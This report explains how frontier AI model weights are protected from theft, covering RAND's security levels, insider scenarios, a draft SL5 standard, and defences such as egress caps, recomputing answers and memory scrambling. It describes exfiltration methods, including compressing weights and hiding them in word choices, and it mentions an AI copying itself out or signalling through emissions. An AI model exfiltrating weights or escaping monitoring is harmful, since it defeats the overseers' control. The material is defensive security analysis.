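There are at least three possible reasons why the public has not heard of a theft: nobody has managed one, the company has not noticed it, or a company or government has discovered one and kept quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

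The lack of public reports of theft should reassure us more about some thieves than others. Someone who stole a model to sell it widely or to embarrass the developer would have to tell people about it. A criminal gang that used one for extortion might reveal the theft through its attacks. An intelligence agency would have good reason to keep the theft secret and could run the model in its own data centres. If its country's models then improved, outsiders might attribute this to better research or to distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic already accuse Chinese companies of.

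Suppose, using invented numbers, that you start out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and an 80 percent chance that such a theft would stay secret. Hearing of no theft should lower your estimate only to about 26 percent. If you also start at 30 percent for a theft by someone who wants to publish the weights, but think that theft would have only a 5 percent chance of staying secret, hearing of none should lower your estimate to about 2 percent. The record is therefore good evidence that no frontier model has been stolen and spread around, but poor evidence about what intelligence agencies hold.

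The record is also short. The statement from Bengio and colleagues covers a period that ended four months before Anthropic held back Claude Mythos as too risky to release. Attackers had less reason to take great risks for the models of 2023 or 2024, because those models offered less that they could not get elsewhere. A company's success in protecting those models is therefore weak evidence that it can protect one that several governments are determined to have.

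### Attackers with AI help

RAND defined its classes on the assumption that people do most of the work, which AI may change. If "several weeks" in the definitions means one month, "several months" means four months and "years" means three years, an OC2 attack takes roughly one person-month of work, an OC3 attack 40, an OC4 attack 1,200 and an OC5 attack 36,000. Each step up takes 30 to 40 times as much work. A lone hacker whose AI systems could do the work of 40 skilled people would have about as much labour available as a criminal syndicate.

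That hacker would match an OC3 attacker only in some respects. AI can search for flaws in software, write convincing messages to employees and read through large amounts of stolen material. It helps less with tasks that depend on money, trust or physical presence. RAND scores OC2 attackers 2 and OC3 attackers 4 at finding a previously unknown software flaw, and good AI tools might close much of that gap. For bribery, the scores are 1 and 4, but the hacker would still need the money and someone willing to take it. No AI system can supply the legal cover and intercepted communications that states in OC4 have. AI probably helps most with the weaker classes and with attacks carried out entirely from a computer.

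RAND expected some of this in 2024. It said tricking staff, cracking passwords and all five AI-specific methods could change very rapidly.

A break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea of what is now possible. Three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security company, said they had used one of Anthropic's models to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there into some internal systems, including the shared repository that holds most of the company's code. A team of three is much closer in size to OC2 than to the ten professionals of OC3. But the three were specialists, and it is unclear from the published account how long they took or whether they could have done it without the model. They did not get the weights, which OpenAI says are not in that repository.

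AI can also help intruders after they get in. The Reuters report in The Indian Express suggests that OpenAI's shared code was so dense and complicated that it put off some thieves in the past, but AI agents can now sort through it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's own coding assistant, if it has broad access, could show employees information they have no permission to see. In a simple version of this problem, prosecutors say the OpenAI engineer used the company's AI tool to find executives' travel details.

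There is also evidence that AI agents can break into a well-defended organisation with little human direction. OpenAI was testing the agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and Alper reports that Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own agents too. These incidents show that the models have much of the necessary skill. They are weaker evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do, because the developers had plenty of computing power and could run their newest models without the usual safeguards.

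More attackers could matter as much as better ones. A company facing one competent attacker with a 10 percent chance of success will probably keep its model. If AI makes 20 people equally competent and each tries independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent. Their attempts would not be fully independent, since fixing a flaw after one attack would also stop later attackers from using it. Even so, protection that was adequate when only a few groups had the skill to attack may not be enough once many do.

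During the early period, the developer can use its newest model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before outsiders have a model as good. This would do little to stop an employee who has permission to copy the weights.

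## The five security levels and what each requires

RAND's 2024 study pairs each of its five attacker classes with a security level, SL1 to SL5, because stopping a bribed employee requires different defences from stopping amateur hackers. The study defines each level by the attacks a system can withstand, not the equipment it contains.

| Level | RAND's definition: a system that... | Who it should stop |
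|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | Hobbyists and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | Professional hackers who work alone, and skilled groups making a modest effort |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
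| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | Intelligence agencies running one of their many ordinary operations |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the institutions most skilled at hacking | The most capable states at full effort |

For the four lower levels, RAND predicts that the system is "likely" to stop the attacks each level covers, but it gives no percentage. For SL5, it claims only that an informed person could reasonably argue that the system would stop "most" top-priority operations by major states, so one successful theft by such a state would not contradict the definition. RAND also considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, because some of the necessary technology did not exist.

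### What each level adds

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark, its estimate of the minimum a system needs to reach that level. Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it.

A company can reach SL1 largely by using modern equipment and a standard cloud provider. It encrypts the weights, asks staff for a second proof of identity as well as a password, and logs which accounts open the weights. It installs software updates within about two weeks and gives new employees basic security training. The security team, which may be one person, looks for flaws at least once a year. SL1 does not require outside testing.

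SL2 consists mostly of ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. The company keeps weights on servers and never on laptops. Only relevant employees can reach them, but that includes the model's whole development team. They log in with a physical security key, and the system records everything they do in a log that nobody can edit. The security team sends staff fake scam messages to find out who needs more training. An accredited outside firm has to try to break in before the company treats the system as secure.

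At SL3 the company assumes that an attacker may already be inside, as an employee or through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. It keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can no longer make copies for their own use. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with a strict limit on how much data comes out. At most 50 should be able to work with the weights freely on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. The company checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights every six months. Suppliers whose staff or software could reach sensitive material have to be as secure as the company. Anyone coming from outside has to pass at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints to reach the machines. The outside testers are now an elite team, and the company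 gives them employee logins and the system's code so that they can imitate an insider.

SL4 is the first level that should stop an intelligence agency, and it affects how the whole company works. The company keeps the weights in a setup physically separate from everything else, and staff leave their phones and laptops outside. No one can get in, alone or with one other person, without further approval. Only approved software can run, and RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the review because they depend on so much other code. The company vets people with direct access in a similar way to the US programme for staff who handle nuclear weapons. It also vets its investors, in case one pressures it to weaken security. Its security team has about 100 people and can veto product decisions. Testers start inside the secure area and look for ways to smuggle data out.

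At SL5, armed guards protect the weights at all times, and nobody works with the weights alone. Except for copies that serve users, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inspectors check the network's devices about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden transmitters. The company builds all of its software and hardware itself or gets it from extremely reliable sources, such as suppliers recommended by national security agencies. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support, because a spy might threaten them. If the company loses an encryption key, it permanently loses the data, because a thief could exploit any way of recovering the key.

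RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the company believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of defeating any one layer, the chance of defeating two is 9 percent. For four layers it is less than 1 percent, and for eight it is less than one in 10,000. But real layers are rarely so independent, because a corrupt administrator or a compromised supplier might get an attacker through several at once.

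### Why a completed checklist does not prove a level

RAND warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company could adopt every measure for SL3 and still have its model stolen by a criminal gang.

Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security does not protect the weights if someone can walk into the data centre, or if an engineer has left a forgotten copy on a test server. A company may also keep copies of the same model for training, research, internal work and customer services, and a thief needs only the least protected one.

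The way RAND built the benchmarks also leaves some risk. As a starting point, RAND included a defence in a level only if it countered an attack that the matching class of attacker had more than a 20 percent chance of carrying out successfully against an average company. An attack with a 15 percent chance therefore did not automatically require a defence. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but several such attacks together could be a serious threat.

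The experts RAND consulted agreed closely about SL1 and SL2, disagreed about details of SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. They also agreed more about which measures belong at a level than about which ones contribute most to security. A company that has adopted nine-tenths of a benchmark's measures therefore can't easily tell whether the missing tenth matters.

Realistic attempts to break in are better evidence of security than a list of installed measures. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and insider logins. Commercial testers can't imitate a state this well. But passing would show only that these teams had failed in the time they had, and some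 governments would not want to show a private company their best methods.

The levels also cover only weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five separate levels for the techniques behind a model, and suggest that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for techniques. They expect the highest levels to be more disruptive for techniques than for weights, because a company would have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations as well as their access to a few servers.

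### A bribed engineer

Suppose an engineer has routine access to a frontier model because she adapts it to new tasks. A foreign buyer offers her several million dollars for a copy of the weights.

At SL1, very little would stop an employee with access to the weights from stealing them. The company trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company devices. The log would record that her account opened the weights, but that alone wouldn't reveal a theft, because opening them is part of her job.

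SL2 makes it somewhat harder for an engineer to steal the weights, and more likely that the theft will be discovered afterwards. The weights are not on her laptop, and she cannot delete the record of what she does. But researchers at SL2 may still copy the weights to another server for their work, so her first step would look normal. RAND does not include insiders among the threats that SL2 addresses, and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. The permanent record might deter an engineer who plans to stay in the country, but probably not one who is about to leave.

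SL3 is the first level designed to stop employees who work with the model every day from stealing its weights. Most importantly, they can no longer read the weights directly. They send data to a program that runs or adjusts the model and returns the result, and the security team has checked that they can't easily use the program to extract the weights. Employees who need to run their own code do so in an environment that releases very little data, or on an isolated network in a room where guards make sure nobody brings in or takes out a storage device. Making a full copy of the weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

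She could try to change the program that restricts her access to the weights. At SL3, at least two people have to approve such a change and security staff review it, so she would need an accomplice or a very well-disguised change. Her colleagues might also notice worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases that led to a conviction for taking data, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest.

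An engineer might approve her own change overnight by breaking into a colleague's computer. SL4 requires at least 24 hours between proposing such a change and putting it into effect, so that several people have a chance to see it. SL4 also limits the data leaving through every connection, not just those that researchers use. At SL5 she would always have a trusted colleague beside her, so the buyer would need to recruit at least two people. A major state might be able to do that, which is partly why the top levels require such extensive vetting.

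These requirements also make legitimate research harder. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for finding bugs and for studying how a model works internally, break the SL3 rules because they give users full access to the weights. A researcher who wants to examine millions of a model's internal values would have to rewrite her tools, work within a small data allowance, or book time in the isolated room. At SL4, an urgent correction to the protected software has to wait a day. At SL5, much of the work requires a trip to a secure building with no internet.

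It is hard to say how much these rules would slow research. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Better tools might resolve part of this disagreement, since a researcher who can work without reading the weights loses little if the company withdraws permission to read them. The burden of SL3 seems reasonable for any model that could cause serious harm, because without it the company depends on the honesty of every person on the development team.

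### The first draft of an SL5 standard

RAND described SL5 only in outline. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn that outline into something a company could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, version 0.1. Contributors include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, though they do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

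The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction, hardware and staff vetting. It adds requirements to a widely used catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A complete standard would need many more controls, which the group plans to take largely from the rules for high-security government systems. The draft has no measures specifically against an AI that tries to copy itself out of the system it runs on, though many of the defences against spies would also help with that.

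Thiergart and colleagues divide the company's systems into two areas, one inside the other. The outer area is a network for developing and running the most sensitive models, with no connection to any outside network. Encrypted lines can link several sites within it, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. The inner area consists of "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. The company must test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers can still experiment quickly in the outer area.

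Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network cable may join two enclaves directly. Anyone moving a large amount of data between them has to carry it on encrypted physical media. This could be a serious problem for companies that train one model across several data centres, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The draft suggests, very tentatively, that some kinds of training might manage with one physical delivery a day. It is still unclear whether encrypted long-distance lines could ever be safe enough against a major state.

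The draft sorts employees into five tiers by what they can access. Everyone fills in a background questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances. People in the third tier must report foreign contacts and face limits on second jobs. Those in the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those in the fifth also face restrictions on what they may do after leaving the company. Only people in the fifth tier may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. The company repeats its checks on them every 13 months, compared with every six months in RAND's benchmark for SL3, although the draft adds intensive monitoring in between.

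Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A private company cannot search government intelligence files, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor its staff. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that government clearances, the obvious alternative, take too long for AI companies and that a very high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens. She also thought that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. A company that dismissed its foreign researchers to satisfy the vetting rules might lose more of its lead than it would through a theft.

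The draft also lets the company's chief security officer or site manager certify that a building meets the standard. The group itself asks whether self-certification means much. It probably means little unless someone independent can inspect the result, because the company certifying the building is also the one that loses if it fails.

### What has to come before the data centre

Some of these requirements are nearly impossible to meet in a finished building. The secure areas follow US intelligence rules for rooms that hold highly classified material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, with no windows except where safety codes require them. Shielding stops radio signals from leaking out, special power equipment stops anyone from learning what the computers are doing by measuring their electricity use, and entrances have two sets of interlocking doors. Architects have to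 plan for all of this, and for the fences and controlled areas around the site, before construction starts.

The racks that hold the machines with the weights need their own shielding, because states can reconstruct information from the faint signals that electronics give off, and a capable AI might be able to send messages by varying its computer's emissions. Thiergart and colleagues ask for 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. They are still unsure whether the racks need this much when the building already has some shielding.

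Chips take even longer, because a manufacturer has to include protection against tampering and against a compromised host computer before it sends the final design to the factory. An AI company that asks for these features once the chips are on sale will have to wait for a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want AI companies to talk to chip makers while the chips are still being designed.

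Because of these delays, the Task Force wants companies to prepare for SL5 before deciding whether to use it. It aims for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to. Nevo similarly argues for having the option, since most of the preparation would not slow current research.

This is a sensible compromise, but six months is about as long as the lag between closed and open-weight models in cyber capabilities. A company that waited until it had a dangerous model before starting the switch could spend the whole early period at a lower security level, and a thief might copy the model in the meantime. To avoid this, the company would have to start when it expected such a model.

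### Serving customers from an isolated network

Most companies earn money by letting customers use their models over the internet. That connection also gives attackers a way in. RAND did not think it feasible in 2024 to defend a connected system against a determined and capable state with standard products and methods. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company protected at SL5 could keep answering requests at all.

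RAND's solution is to separate the copies of the model that serve users from the rest. Training and much of the research would take place on the isolated network. Each copy that answers users would sit in a tamper-proof device that accepts requests and returns answers but cannot release the weights. RAND knew of no working example for AI models and noted that such devices would not prevent customers from misusing the model through ordinary access.

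Thiergart and colleagues are stricter and allow no publicly accessible systems on the SL5 network. They have in mind a company whose AI does most of its research, and they expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. It could presumably still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres. But a company that needed the income from its best model would have a strong reason to avoid SL5.

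Nevo would begin with small government-backed sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. These could serve government clients and house models found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale centres would follow, which the government would own and run with private companies. They would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is a large sum but not out of proportion to what the leading companies already spend on computing.

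Isolation also conflicts with the idea that the well-run majority will use its lead for defence. A hospital or water company can't send requests to a model that has no outside connection. The developer could instead bring in copies of their software, have the model search them for flaws, and carry the results out. The draft standard allows outside data in after screening, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect material designed to manipulate an AI. An attacker who expected the model to examine a particular program could hide such material in it. This help would also be slower than an online service and would reach only the organisations the developer had time for.

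### Whether anything can stop a determined state

Some of the experts RAND consulted believed that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They can point to many organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. RAND's examples include US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme. According to news reports that RAND cites, the Stuxnet attackers got their software into Iran's nuclear facilities with the help of a mole and through hacked suppliers.

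At the other extreme, some experts thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker. This is hard to reconcile with the breaches, though the breaches do not prove the pessimists right either. The attackers in Iran needed to get a small program in, but someone stealing a frontier model has to get a terabyte or more out, which gives the defender more to notice and restrict. Successful operations also become famous more often than failed ones.

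The more common reply is that imperfect protection is still useful. Thiergart is confident that companies can make attacks much more expensive, though she does not promise that SL5 would defeat every state. Higher costs reduce the number of thieves, since even the strongest agencies have to ration their greatest efforts. Delay also helps, because a thief who succeeds only after the early period gains almost nothing.

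One definition from an online forum quantifies this as an 80 to 90 percent chance of defeating a top-priority effort over two years, which leaves a 10 to 20 percent chance of theft. If the risk were constant over time, it would be about 3 to 5 percent for an early period of six months. These odds are acceptable for many purposes, and far better than leaving the weights within reach of every skilled gang, but they are still uncomfortable for a model that could help someone kill millions of people.

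The risk of theft rises if several states try. With three independent efforts over two years, a system that met the forum's definition would have about a 27 to 49 percent chance of losing its weights. To keep the total risk at 10 percent, the company would need about a 97 percent chance of defeating each effort.

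## Technical limits on copying weights out

An attacker who breaks into a computer running a frontier model still has to get about a terabyte of weights out, whereas the answers that the computer sends to customers are mostly short pieces of text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the defender also benefits because these computers do much the same thing all day, multiplying large tables of numbers and producing text, which makes unusual activity easier to spot. The attacker benefits from the huge number of customer requests, because the company has to keep the connection open to answer them.

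### How long a copy takes

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs:

time to copy = file size ÷ outbound data per day that escapes checking

If a model's weights fill one terabyte and a thief can send out one gigabyte a day unchecked, copying them takes 1,000 days. If the file is ten times smaller, or the daily limit ten times higher, it takes 100 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression can make weights 16 to 100 times smaller, which could cut the time for a theft from months to days.

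A slow copy also gives the company more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, but stress that the true figure depends heavily on the situation. The table below uses their figure and a more optimistic one.

| File size | Data escaping checks per day | Time to copy | Chance of going unnoticed at 0.1% a day | At 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
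| 1 terabyte | 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 100 gigabytes | 1 gigabyte | 100 days | 90% | 37% |
| 1 terabyte | 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 90% | 37% |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 gigabytes | 10 days | 99% | 90% |

A company can also use the formula to limit how much data leaves its network unchecked. To protect a one-terabyte model from theft for an early period of six months, it can let about 5.5 gigabytes a day leave unchecked. If a thief could compress the weights to a hundredth of their size, the limit would have to be about 55 megabytes a day. The company should plan for the smaller file, since it cannot know how well a thief will compress the weights.

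### Caps on outbound traffic

The most direct defence is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a statement from May 2025, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" of this kind. ("Egress" means outbound traffic.)

The cap has to be high enough to serve customers, and a popular service sends out a lot of text. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a company that sends out about 1,000 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy a one-terabyte model in a day, but the company would presumably notice that customers were getting no answers. A careful thief would instead use only the spare capacity that the company keeps for busy periods. If that is a tenth of the total, copying the model takes ten days. A cap alone would therefore delay theft from a large service by only days or weeks.

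Companies can tighten caps by handling text separately from pictures, speech and video, which take up far more space. Brown and colleagues estimate that someone who receives ten pages of text, one picture and half an hour of speech a day gets about 1,000 times as much data as someone who receives only the text. They suggest separating the machines that hold the language model's weights from those that send finished pictures and audio to customers, so that the company can allow the machines with the weights to send out only text. Rinberg and colleagues would also block any outgoing message that does not answer an incoming request.

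The company needs to limit the total data leaving all its machines, as well as the amount leaving each one. If 10,000 servers each leaked a different ten-thousandth of the weights at the same moment, the whole model could be copied out before anyone reacted. The company also needs someone with the authority to cut the connection when traffic looks suspicious.

Caps do not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, or from copying them from a backup or a developer's machine that the caps do not cover. Anthropic lists its caps among measures to protect weights from non-state attackers, so it does not present them as a defense against a capable government.

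### Recomputing a sample of answers

If a cap on outgoing data leaves room only for customers' answers, a thief can try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. A filter for strange text will catch crude attempts, such as long strings of digits, but a skilled attacker can encode the data in the choice between natural-sounding words.

Rinberg and colleagues propose to catch this by checking whether the model would have given that answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, request and seed, the software should pick the same tokens again. The company therefore logs every request, answer and seed, and a separate computer recomputes a random sample of the answers.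 The security team investigates any answer that differs too much from the recomputed one.

The match is imperfect because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same request with the same seed 1,000 times, about 95 percent of the token positions in the answers had only one continuation. For a small Llama model on their own equipment, the figure was 99.8 percent. An attacker can hide data only at the few positions where more than one token would pass the check.

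This makes it possible to calculate how much could leak. If the checker would accept two tokens at some point, the attacker's choice between them conveys one bit of information. A choice among eight conveys three bits, and a free choice from the model's whole vocabulary conveys about 16. If 2 percent of points allow two tokens and the rest allow only one, the attacker can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, about 800 times less than with a free choice.

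The paper models the problem as a "security game". The attacker receives a random string of bits, which represents the weights, and must encode it in an answer of limited length. A warden who knows the seed decides whether to flag the answer. The attacker wins if the warden lets the answer through and an accomplice outside can reconstruct the whole string. A checking rule is secure if it rarely flags honest answers and the attacker's chance of winning is barely better than it would be by guessing. If the paper's other assumptions hold, the resulting limits apply to every way of hiding data, including ways not yet invented.

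Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, using 500 requests and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they found that an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing data, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, the attacker could send out only 5 gigabytes of stolen data a day instead of 1,000, so copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. That is longer than a six-month early period, but a thief who could shrink the file to a tenth of its size would need only about 20 days.

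Checking for hidden data seems to require a manageable amount of computing. The checking computer can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times as efficient as generating it again token by token. It also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. A single odd answer may not prove much, but a sample of about 12,500 would have the same chance of including at least 100.

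False alarms are a bigger uncertainty. The paper gives the rate as below 1 percent in its abstract and as 0.01 percent in its list of contributions. A million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second, and a security team would find 10,000 much harder to handle. Some of the alarms would still be useful, because the same check finds software faults.

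The method assumes that the attacker may control the computer running the model and everything it sends, but not the log, the seeds, the choice of sample or the checking computer. The checking computer only has to report whether an answer passed, so a company could protect it by isolating it almost completely. An attacker who gets into both computers can defeat the check. The check also doesn't stop someone with physical access to the machines, or someone who sends signals by another route, such as small delays between answers. It doesn't prevent distillation either, because the customer is collecting the model's genuine answers.

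A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), presents a test that a company can run on its traffic after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level it chooses. A test that doesn't allow for this repetition will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. In trials on four models, the new test quickly caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed. But some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for at least 250 answers.

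A leak of 0.02 bits per token matters much more for small secrets than for weights. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take 400 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 12,800, roughly the length of a long report. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the model might need only the key. The company therefore has to keep its keys away from the machines that answer customers.

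### Confidential computing

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and while sending them over a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. At that point, an administrator or an intruder with enough control of the machine can read them. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by creating a protected area inside the processor. The weights stay encrypted until they enter this area, and the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read them there.

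The company also needs to know that the protected area is genuine before it releases the key to the weights. The hardware therefore produces an attestation, a cryptographic proof of what the hardware is and which software it is running. The company can then run its model in someone else's data centre without having to trust the owner's staff.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities, based on the views of more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research. The major chip makers and cloud companies already sell versions of it, but Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and everyday use. There is no common standard for attestation, managing keys is difficult at scale, and engineers need new ways to debug systems they cannot inspect. Most work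 so far also concerns finished models, although training systems hold equally sensitive material.

The protection also has physical limits. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that current AI chips control which programs can read their main memory but do not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights every time the model used them would be too slow. The protected area also extends only as far as the chip maker's own connections. If a company spreads a model over several racks or different makes of chip, data may pass through equipment outside that area, and one unprotected machine is enough to defeat the protection. Jain and colleagues put the extra delay at about 10 to 20 percent, which they say discourages many companies from using the technology.

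Confidential computing is most useful against remote intruders and curious administrators. It may not stop someone who can take the hardware apart and examine it with specialised equipment. It also relies on the chip maker and whoever approves the software, and a state that had compromised either might not need to break the encryption.

### Scrambling the weights in chip memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, is meant for cases where an attacker can read a chip's memory. Software for running models usually stores the weights in large unbroken blocks, in a predictable order, because this is fast. An attacker with a raw copy of the memory can use that order to work out where each part of the model begins and ends.

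CloakLM loads the model's layers in a random order and scatters small pieces of them around the memory. The legitimate software keeps a map so it can find them. CloakLM also fills spare capacity on the link between the chip and the host computer with meaningless traffic, which leaves an attacker less room to copy data over it.

In tests on models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, CloakLM cut the share of memory in unbroken blocks from over 90 percent to below 3 percent. In about eight hours, the researchers could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The model answered as quickly as before, as long as the software did not reshuffle the memory too often.

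These results are promising, but eight hours is short compared with the years and $1 billion a state might spend on a theft. The attack methods tested were also designed for memory in its usual order, and an attacker who knew about CloakLM would probably try something else. The researchers simulated one of the two attacks in software, using a small image classifier and no physical listening device. Their standard is that rebuilding a stolen model should cost more than training an equivalent one, and an eight-hour test cannot show whether CloakLM meets it.

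Brown and colleagues tested another form of scrambling, which regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. They found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, but that recovering a whole model was much harder.

Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM offers no protection if the attacker controls the host computer's software, because the attacker can read the map. They also accept that someone with unrestricted physical control of a chip can always recover some data. CloakLM is most useful against outsiders who share a data centre with the model, or who can listen in on the hardware but cannot take over the machine.

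### Watermarks that trace a copy

A watermark is a pattern the company hides in the weights so that it can recognise a copy later. If each data centre has a slightly different pattern, the company can use a stolen copy to work out where it was taken from and roughly when. The company can then fix the security weakness, and investigators have fewer suspects.

Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights. They added an error-correcting code, which keeps the message readable if some of its bits change. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one chip. After they retrained the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the message without error.

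That was a short period of ordinary retraining. The researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the watermark, which a capable thief would try to do. Even so, a company loses little by adding watermarks.

A watermark can identify a stolen copy only after the theft, and only if the company gets hold of the weights. It might deter an employee who hopes to sell a copy, since the buyer could leak it or get caught. It would also help after a public leak like that of Meta's LLaMA. But an intelligence agency could run its copy in a secret data centre, where nobody could check for the watermark, and a terrorist group may not care about being traced.

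### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues also propose a more detailed version of the tamper-proof device that RAND suggested for serving customers. Their "secure weight module" would hold the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a sealed case, with no command for reading the weights. They rank it eighth in importance.

Confidential computing adds a protected area to a general-purpose machine, but its security still depends on dozens of hardware and software components. A module built to run finished models would have no operating system and could perform only the operations those models need. Its memory would have one section for the weights and another for requests and answers, with fixed circuits between them that prevent weights from crossing over. If sensors detected someone opening the case, the module would erase its secrets. Engineers might also be able to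 prove mathematically that some kinds of leak are impossible in a module this simple, which is probably impractical for an ordinary AI chip.

Banks and governments already use sealed devices to guard encryption keys, but those contain fairly simple chips. The module would need the power of a full AI processor, and Gekker and colleagues suggest that it should lose less than 10 percent of normal performance. Existing tamper-resistance standards were not written with the most capable states in mind. Leading firms estimate that protection against such states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Nobody has built one, so its effectiveness has not been measured and it cannot protect the models that companies are training now.

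A finished module would be the only one of these defences designed to withstand a major state that has physical possession of the machine. A thief could still try to steal the versions that researchers examine and retrain, or recruit someone at the factory that makes the modules. Distillation would also still be possible, because the module has to output answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem for many uses of AI and suggest that the module reveal as little as possible with each answer, for example by withholding the model's intermediate reasoning.

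## How well the leading companies are protected now

The *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not intelligence agencies. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify the report and that neither company had immediately answered its request for comment.

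In Gupta's newspaper article *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Brianna Rosen said neither company was "even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council, has examined how both companies protect themselves. She said better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. Anne Neuberger, who has run intelligence operations for the National Security Agency (NSA) and served as a deputy national security adviser, thinks both companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

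Neither Anthropic's reply nor OpenAI's contradicts the rating. Anthropic said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, and that the problem called for continued cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI called the security of its models a top priority and said it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the report.

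The exact rating depends on two people whose evidence outsiders cannot check. The broader claim that neither company could reliably stop a capable state has better support, because Rosen made it under her own name and Anthropic had already said much the same about itself.

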